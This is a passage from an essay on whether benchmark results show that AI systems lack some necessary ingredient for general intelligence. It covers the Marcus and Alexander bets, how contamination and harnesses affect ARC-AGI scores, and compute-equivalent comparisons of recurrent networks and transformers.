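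These probabilities concern only the test. Suppose the observer reaches a probability of 0.80 that passing the test requires X, and thinks there is a 50% chance that any generally intelligent system would pass. If these two premises are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. The argument from this test is therefore probably unsound, though general intelligence might need X for some other reason.

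### When every leading model has the ingredient

If everyone who could compete chose to use X, then a leaderboard where every high-scoring system uses X is no evidence that X is necessary.

All the high scores would belong to transformers if transformers were necessary for high scores, but also if they were unnecessary and every well-funded developer built one anyway. Seeing only transformers among the high scorers is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it cannot favor either one. We would need serious attempts without transformers to learn whether they are necessary, and a list of the leading models contains none.

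Today's models are alike because they descend from the same research. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander traces chatbots through discoveries including the transformer in 2017, training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and longer reasoning at test time in 2024. He says Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent "common ancestor" with all other chatbots. He also expects the leading companies not to risk a new approach while scaling up current models still works. That is a sound commercial reason to use transformers, whether or not anything else could work.

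The leaderboard also leaves out the systems that would best help settle whether X is necessary. A small experimental model without X may have failed for lack of money and so won't appear among the leaders, and a large one may never have been built.

Lack of variation is just as much of a problem for someone who thinks the leading models are missing a necessary ingredient X. If they all lack X and all fail, their failures may count as only one or two independent attempts because the models are so similar. There is also no comparable system with X to show that adding it would help.

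### Whether repeated failures count

Sceptics can reply that they rely on the same kinds of failure recurring in model after model, not on a single failure. By Bayes' rule, repeated failures can be stronger evidence than one.

Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an earlier round of his exchange with Pinker, covers whether scaling, which means training larger models of the same kind on more data, would lead to human-level AI. Pinker suggested that a model that fails at something people find easy may lack a mechanism that the human mind has. He did not treat any one test as decisive. He saw the failures that Marcus and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, kept finding as scientific probes of a hypothesis, which researchers should refine as they learn more.

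Pinker also had other evidence. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, equivalent to some 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get fairly good at language in about three years. Children also need social and perceptual context to learn to speak, and GPT-3 did not. This evidence is much stronger than a list of blunders, but it mostly supports a different conclusion, that the human mind doesn't work like GPT-3. Pinker separated this from the question of how engineers should build AI, and pointed out that a machine can match or exceed a natural system by working differently, as aeroplanes do. Children's need for perceptual context therefore doesn't show that a machine needs it too.

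Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders. He added that even if they did, it would not show that they were approaching AGI, because he considers "general intelligence" an ill-defined idea and thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. If he is right, nobody can say whether every generally intelligent system would pass a test, or whether passing is enough to show general intelligence, so benchmark arguments on both sides fail.

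Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but he argued that some systems would obviously qualify, such as a computer that simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and ran a thousand times faster. Such a machine would show that general intelligence is possible in a computer. But it would reproduce every feature of the brain at once, so its success would not show which features mattered. Aaronson thought the engineering question would become much clearer by the end of the decade, as people found out whether larger models could reject absurd premises or generate original mathematical proofs. Models were generating original proofs by 2026.

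The record of specific failures since then favours the scalers. Alexander gave the advanced version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked the answers. It also got four clearly right out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that none of Marcus's examples had identified a permanent limit, but granted that Marcus might still be right that something was missing.

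Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that what matters is whether the general problem recurs, not whether the model still fails on a particular sentence. Davis also pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed any questions that the newer model had started getting wrong, because Alexander had retested only those that the older models got wrong. On the full set of questions, Davis found a much smaller improvement.

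It is right to test for the general problem with new questions, because a model may have merely learned the old ones. But a failure on the new questions supports one view over its rival only if the rival view makes that failure less likely. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many, so finding them would not have favored either side's view.

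Alexander's other bet was a better test, because the two sides expected different results. In June 2022, a commenter called Vitor argued that image generators struggled with complicated prompts because they lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander bet him that by June 2025 a generator would get at least three of five agreed prompts right, with ten tries at each. One prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best score was zero in June 2022, one that September, two in January 2024 and, by Alexander's own marking, three in December 2024. GPT-4o got all five right in June 2025.

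An observer who began at 0.30 and treated the three failures as independent would have reached 0.46 by early 2024, and then had to lower that figure. Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but not that image generators had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or similar ones may have been in the training data. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new prompt whose characters included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear.

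Marcus predicted in 2025 that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. If he is right about the failures, that will support his explanation only to the extent that people who expect scaling to be enough would have predicted that they would be hard to find by then.

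## Checking what the score measures, with ARC-AGI as the case

Marcus thought GPT-4o might have trained on the prompts from Alexander's image bet. If it did, its success reflects exposure to those prompts and is weak evidence of the skill in dispute.

The Winograd Schema Challenge went wrong in a different way. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed it in the early 2010s as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing a word reverses the answer. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. The designers thought a machine would need common sense to do well. By 2019, language models were answering about 90% of the questions correctly. Davis and Morgenstern later joined Gary Marcus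 and others in arguing that the models had done so without acquiring common sense.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something like intelligence or anxiety that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. When a test lacks construct validity, a system may score well without the ability, which undermines arguments based on its success, or score badly despite having the ability, which undermines arguments based on its failure.

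Contamination and shortcuts usually raise scores. A model using a shortcut may never have seen the test items, but it relies on a rule that happens to work on them, like the word association that can solve the councilmen sentence. Keeping the test secret therefore protects against contamination but not against shortcuts that also work on the secret items.

A harness raises a score if it contains a strategy for the test and lowers it if it withholds something the model needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, hired researchers to build harnesses for a set of small puzzle games and let them see only three of the games. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in a variant of another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% inside one of those harnesses. In yet another game, it scored 0.0% both ways.

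The effect doesn't average out over a whole benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for two late-2026 models on the full set of such games. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in a plain harness and 97.5% in one that used its developer's own memory features. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively. Each model's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the differences of about 48 and 30 points came entirely from the surrounding software.

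ARC-AGI is a good case for this check because its designers worked harder than most to prevent contamination and shortcuts, and because people have repeatedly used its scores to argue what AI is missing.

### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet released the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and simple notions of shape and symmetry. A person takes about 30 seconds on an average task.

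Every ARC-AGI task has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and each comes with too few examples for a system to learn the pattern statistically. Because ordinary people find the tasks easy, any generally intelligent system would plausibly solve them. Failing ARC-AGI is therefore better evidence that a system lacks general intelligence than failing a test like Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody at the ARC Prize Foundation claims that passing is enough for general intelligence.

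For five years, models scaled up by pre-training alone scored poorly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and that GPT-4o, trained with far more compute, scored only 5% in 2024.

Much cruder programs did better. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. Later programs of this kind solved up to 50%. None of them was generally intelligent, so a fairly high score on ARC-AGI-1 was never good evidence of general intelligence. In 2024 the best competition result rose to 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network updates its weights on a task's examples before answering it.

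### o3 and the missing ingredient

In December 2024, the Foundation tested two configurations of a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 100 semi-private tasks. These tasks are unpublished, but the Foundation has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
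| Tokens (chunks of text processed) | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The extra 11.8 points took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

The claim in ARC Prize's announcement that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" is wrong if "architecture" means the design of the network. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and ARC Prize was guessing that the model searched through many possible lines of reasoning, perhaps with another model judging them. A network with the same design as GPT-4's could do that after different training.

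The more careful claim was that o3, unlike earlier language models, could recombine what it knew to deal with a new task. The Foundation maintains this view in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, where it holds that base language models, those without test-time adaptation, can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. It adds that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026.

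There is a decent case that doing well on ARC-AGI requires adapting at test time. Base models gained almost nothing from years of scaling, and then models that reasoned at test time jumped to human-like scores. The other methods that had worked, brute-force search and test-time training, also did something new for each task while solving it. In that broad sense, all the successful approaches on record adapted at test time.

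But o3 differed from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The training was legitimate, since the Foundation publishes those tasks so that developers can teach a system the format. OpenAI also confirmed in April 2025 that the publicly released o3 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested.

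### Dense sampling and the colour code

The Foundation itself has raised the strongest objection to reading ARC-AGI scores as a measure of adaptation. A developer can have a model invent and solve tasks like the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks so densely that a hidden task will probably resemble one the model has already practised. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this dense sampling and accepts that it could reduce or remove the need for test-time adaptation. The Foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

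Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits, while people see them in colour, by a convention in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither this convention nor ARC-AGI, yet Gemini's reasoning referred to a green target and a magenta pattern, with the correct digits beside them.

The model must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the kind of puzzle from the layout of the digits alone. This is good evidence that Gemini was exposed to ARC-AGI material, but not that it had seen the hidden tasks, since the public ones use the same code. The evidence also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added.

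Nobody has gotten a base model to pass, which would refute the claim that test-time adaptation is necessary, and the models that the Foundation suspects of benefiting from dense sampling all reason at test time. But if dense sampling can remove the need for adaptation, then adaptation isn't strictly necessary for a high score, and a high score doesn't show that a system adapted. The remaining claim is that a system needs to adapt to tasks *unlike anything in its training data*. This was Chollet's original concern, but testing it requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders don't know.

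ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. The Foundation released it in March 2025 with harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average. It had expected o3 to score under 30% even with a large compute budget. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize put the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. A more elaborate system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. By July 2026, Anthropic's newest model had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Better reasoning and denser practice could both produce this rise, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

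### Games without instructions

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make dense sampling harder. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, watch what happens, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, over several levels of increasing difficulty.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for the competition. The Foundation meant the hidden games to differ in kind from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. It also published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, which shows that a score on the public set proves little.

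The score measures efficiency, not just completion. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is:

min(1.15, h / a)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth carries 5/15. Two very different players can get similar scores. A system that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, while one that matched the baseline on the first two levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

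The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

These are the main results from 2026, with the two sets of games kept apart.

| When | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
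| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Semi-private | Standard, revised prompt | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

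Scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% OpenAI announced with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first figure comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because the Foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

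### What the low scores measured

Soon after the launch, the Foundation studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below half a percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the models usually noticed what an action did but failed to use this to understand the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container to match the target and then dip it. The models also mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes won a level with a wrong theory that failed on the next one.

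These failures look like those of a system with no world model and no ability to learn from experience. They are close to ideal examples for people who think language models lack both.

Some of the trouble was in the harness, though. The standard prompt told each model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, on the expectation that the model would write down its thoughts. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT and Gemini models often replied with just an action, leaving no notes to carry over. On 1 June the Foundation announced a new prompt that made this expectation explicit. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

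*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a larger problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

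OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the private reasoning, and it summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the Foundation later found an even larger gap of the same kind when it tested GPT-6 Astra itself.

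So part of what looked like an inability to learn came from deleting what the model had learned. But even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. It also used a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories much as OpenAI had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort.

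| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the model's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned. It scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness. With that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gap in the bottom row probably came from how each harness handled the history of the game. Surprisingly, in the standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it wrote fuller notes when it could not reason privately.

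Long reasoning before each move was therefore not necessary for a near-perfect score, at least for this model. The system still had to adapt by discovering the rules of each game as it played, but for that it needed only a record of what had happened.

The best-known result was 99.9%, which people compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that the site's earlier coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

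The two results are directly comparable only if the standard harness stayed the same between July and September. It probably did. The last announced change was the new prompt of 1 June, before the Foundation published either result. OpenAI's July account of the harness, which kept past moves and visible notes but not private reasoning, fits the description the Foundation gave with the Astra results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two harnesses separately, which it did not do in July. The Foundation's description leaves out the 175,000-character limit, so that may have changed, but it seems unlikely to account for a 55-point jump on its own.

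Scores from before the summer are less comparable with later ones because both the prompt and the scoring changed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the human baseline changed from the second-best player to the median player, which made it easier to match, and the cap on a level's efficiency rose from 1.0 to 1.15. Scores near zero would have stayed near zero, but these changes could partly explain a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%.

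### The case for a plain harness

After all this, the standard harness may look like a mistake. The Foundation has good reasons for keeping it.

The Foundation's main argument is that an engineer who knows the games can build a strategy into the harness, so that the score partly measures the engineer's intelligence. Its best evidence is a harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and made no difference on another. The Foundation wants to test models the way it tests people, who arrive at the test centre without a briefing, tools or practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also predicts that any harness idea general enough to matter will be built into commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning was after starting out as a way of prompting GPT-3.

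A uniform harness also stops companies from choosing whichever setup gives them the highest score. For example, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports that the company's software raised Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, but the company presumably used the public ones, since outsiders cannot run the semi-private games. Without an agreed harness and set of games, a reader can learn very little from such a score.

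The weakness in the Foundation's position is that the same test conditions can put some test-takers at a disadvantage. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move is worse off than they were, unless it is good at leaving itself notes. The same harness also hurts some models more than others, depending on how their developers trained them. GPT and Gemini gave up their notes because of a hint that other models took.

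The Decoder reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of ARC-AGI but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought clear reporting would deal with it. The Foundation now publishes both results.

That seems right, because the two harnesses are useful for different arguments. The plain one suits someone ranking models, but someone arguing that a kind of system *cannot* do something has to show that it fails under the most favourable conditions that don't give away the answer. Failure in the plain harness is much weaker evidence of that. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol looked incapable of learning a game in the plain harness but could finish it with its memory intact.

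### The competition results of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Foundation announced the results of its annual competition, in which entries run offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and the separate Grand Prize for that benchmark went unclaimed.

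The competition allows harnesses built specifically for the puzzles, so these scores don't measure general intelligence in the Foundation's sense. But they are useful for studying which ingredients are needed for a high score, because the winners have to publish their methods.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one. Despite the name, public leaderboards in these competitions rank entries on unpublished tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that they can consult later. During a game, the agents learn only through these files and the text in the model's context, and no weights change in response to the test games.

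Frieder's entry did not need to update its weights on each new task. An observer could easily have concluded that such updates were necessary, because the winning entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training. Frieder credits the scores to many choices that worked together rather than to any single component, which is also a reason to be careful about inferring a missing ingredient from leaderboard results.

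At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Small networks like it, of which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is the best known, suggest that a system can solve a fair share of these puzzles without training on internet text. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of that text and scored 5% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

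### Which readings survived

The claim that larger pre-training runs would not be enough for ARC-AGI-1 has held up well. According to the Foundation, base models were still failing in March 2026, about six years after GPT-3 scored zero. This covers only the models that companies have built, so it doesn't show that no base model could ever pass.

A weaker form of the claim that test-time adaptation was the missing ingredient still holds. Adding it was what worked, but nobody has separated its contribution from the effect of practice on similar tasks, and the Foundation accepts that enough practice could replace it. The claim is safer for ARC-AGI-3, but also close to trivial, because a player that doesn't know a game's rules and has never met a similar game has to learn them while playing.

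More specific versions of the claim held up less well. Updating weights at test time turned out to be optional, and GPT-6 Astra did not need long reasoning before each move.

ARC Prize's diagnosis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may have fairly described how those two models played, but within a few months, later results had undercut it as evidence that language models in general can't form a world model. The harness explains some of the later improvement, but GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in what was apparently the same harness, so the models had also become much better.

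The Foundation had also expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The Foundation acknowledges this and repeats what it said when it launched the benchmark, that finishing ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of general intelligence.

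It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. A great strength of Chollet's benchmarks so far, as evidence about missing ingredients, is that ordinary people can do them. If most people turn out to be bad at inventing things on demand, a model's failure on the new test will be much weaker evidence of what general intelligence requires.

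## Comparing at equal compute, with recurrence as the case

Even on a sound test, a system can win because its developers used more compute. OpenAI's o3 preview scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 in its higher-compute configuration. If the two configurations had also differed in architecture, an observer could easily have credited the extra points to the architecture. Better tuning or better-suited hardware can mislead in the same way.

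### Tuning and hardware

Before training a network, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best settings differ between designs, and finding them takes many trial runs. Researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own new design than the old one they want to beat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. A 2025 study found very little difference between the optimizers SGD and Adam for training transformers once SGD had the right settings, although people had long thought SGD was inherently worse.

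*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time worked through instructions one by one, while a neural network needs an enormous number of simple multiplications that can be done in parallel. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to do this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

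A lack of suitable chips largely held neural networks back in 1995, but someone comparing benchmark scores could have concluded that they lacked an essential ingredient. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, designed to handle rotation and spatial structure better than standard image networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips now built for standard networks. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers build for the ideas that already work. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware.

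### Scaling curves and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually track a language model's training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and the excess loss is the part above that floor. A scaling curve shows how excess loss falls as training compute rises. It is often close to a power law:

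excess loss = a × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, a sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. The table shows two hypothetical designs, with C in multiples of a reference amount.

| Compute (C) | Design A: 2.0 × C^(−0.10) | Design B: 2.6 × C^(−0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| 190 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Suppose A has some ingredient that B lacks. The ingredient would appear to help in an experiment at C = 10 and to hurt in one at C = 10,000, although both experiments compare the designs at equal compute. The curves cross where 2.0 × C^(−0.10) = 2.6 × C^(−0.15), which gives C^0.05 = 1.3, so C = 1.3^20, or about 190. A comparison at a single compute budget can't reveal a crossing, so a fair test needs several budgets.

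The lead is easier to grasp as a compute-equivalent gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculate this by dividing the compute of a baseline model by the compute of an equally good but more efficient one. In the example, B reaches an excess loss of 0.65 at C = 10,000. A would need C ≈ 72,500 to reach the same loss, so the gain is about 7.

The gain depends on where we measure it. If we start from A's result at C = 10,000 instead, B can match it with C ≈ 2,670, and the gain is only about 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute and not as one number. For two power laws, with a and α for the older design and b and β for the newer one, it works out as:

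gain(C) = (a / b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Here C is the older design's compute. If the two curves fall equally fast, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If the newer design's curve falls faster, the gain grows with the budget.

A finite gain, however large, shows only that an ingredient saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design's performance may level off, in which case no amount of compute will raise it further and the gain is undefined. An ingredient is strictly necessary for some level of performance only if every design without it levels off below that level. But a large enough finite gain can make an ingredient necessary in the resource-limited sense. If designs without it need 350 times as much compute, and nobody can afford more than 50 times as much, nobody will succeed without it until compute gets cheaper.

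### Recurrence before and after 2017

For years, recurrent networks dominated language processing. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, combining each new word with a summary of everything before it. Learned gates control what the summary keeps. In 2016, nearly all of the best language systems used recurrence, and someone could have concluded from this that language requires it.

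*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which had no recurrence and beat the best recurrent systems at translation. Attention lets the network draw directly on any earlier word, while an LSTM has to carry information forward one step at a time. An LSTM also has to process its training text in order, whereas a transformer can process every position at once. Graphics chips are very good at such parallel work, so the transformer probably succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware.

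Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50, using training compute figures from the 2017 paper. The upper figure comes from a comparison with ConvS2S, which used convolutions to combine neighbouring words and had no recurrence either. So the 50 doesn't measure the gain from dropping recurrence.

### The 2018 argument for recurrence

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) argued in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* that recurrence still mattered for handling the nested structure of sentences, which isn't apparent from word order. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A system that looks only at nearby words will get this wrong.

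Tran and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on English sentences and tested whether the models chose the correct verb form. They tuned each design separately, trying two to four layers and up to 512 units per layer. Both designs did well, but the LSTMs were consistently more accurate. Their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and the number of misleading nouns in between. Tran and colleagues suggest that an LSTM must learn the structure of the sentence because it has to compress everything it has read into one summary.

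Their other test used an artificial language with six words and the operators "and", "or" and "not". The network had to work out how two statements were logically related, for example whether one implied the other. The two designs performed about equally when trained on statements of every length, but when the training set included only statements with up to six operators, the LSTMs did better, including on longer statements.

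Tran and colleagues conclude that recurrence "should not be sacrificed for efficiency" when hierarchical structure matters. They say that the LSTMs won "slightly but consistently", but concede that transformers did as well or better at translation. Their experiments were a reasonable test of which design handles hierarchical structure better at one scale. They are weak evidence that this ability requires recurrence, because they give only one point on each design's scaling curve, and the curves for these two designs sometimes cross. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at modelling speech sounds at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformers in that study improved faster with scale.

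Some of the LSTM's advantage on verbs may also just reflect that it was a slightly better language model in general at this size. Its perplexity on ordinary next-word prediction was 67.06, compared with 69.14 for the transformer (lower is better).

Later work found that transformers can learn hierarchical rules if they train for long enough. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) describes tasks whose training examples fit both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler rule that ignores it. Only the structural rule gets the test examples right. Transformers kept improving on the test examples long after their scores on examples like the training data had stopped rising. Stopping when those ordinary scores levelled off is a sensible way to save compute, but anyone who did so would have concluded that transformers couldn't learn the rule. *Sometimes I am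 a Tree* (2024) describes this work as tracing the earlier failures to insufficient training. It also examines how unstable the learned rule can be and links the instability to the training data.

These tasks differ from those Tran and colleagues used, so their 2018 measurements still hold. But a network without recurrent layers did learn hierarchical structure, so recurrent layers are not necessary for learning it. The remaining question is how much compute networks need to learn it with and without those layers.

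### LSTMs and transformers at equal compute

Gundlach and colleagues compared the compute that recurrent networks and transformers need for language modelling in general. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They chose the learning rates for the full runs from short trials of eight rates at each of eleven sizes per design. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOPs upward. They also tested a "retro" transformer, with four later improvements replaced by older versions.

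| Design | Fitted excess loss (C in FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The modern transformer led throughout the experiment, and its lead grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the formula for the gain grows as C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimate a gain of 352 from switching from an LSTM to an early transformer.

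The switch mattered far more than any later change. The curves for the retro and modern transformers fall at nearly the same rate, and the other changes the team tested give a combined gain of less than 10x at small scales. The separate gains also don't simply multiply. Their product for all the changes since the LSTM was 21.7x, but the team measured a gain of 7.9x when it made all the changes together.

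The main weakness of these results is extrapolation. The experiments used around 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs, while the 2023 level is 1.3 × 10^22, roughly 100,000 times more. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements from the LSTM to 2023 together produced a 3,360-fold gain. When they changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing the curve at that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

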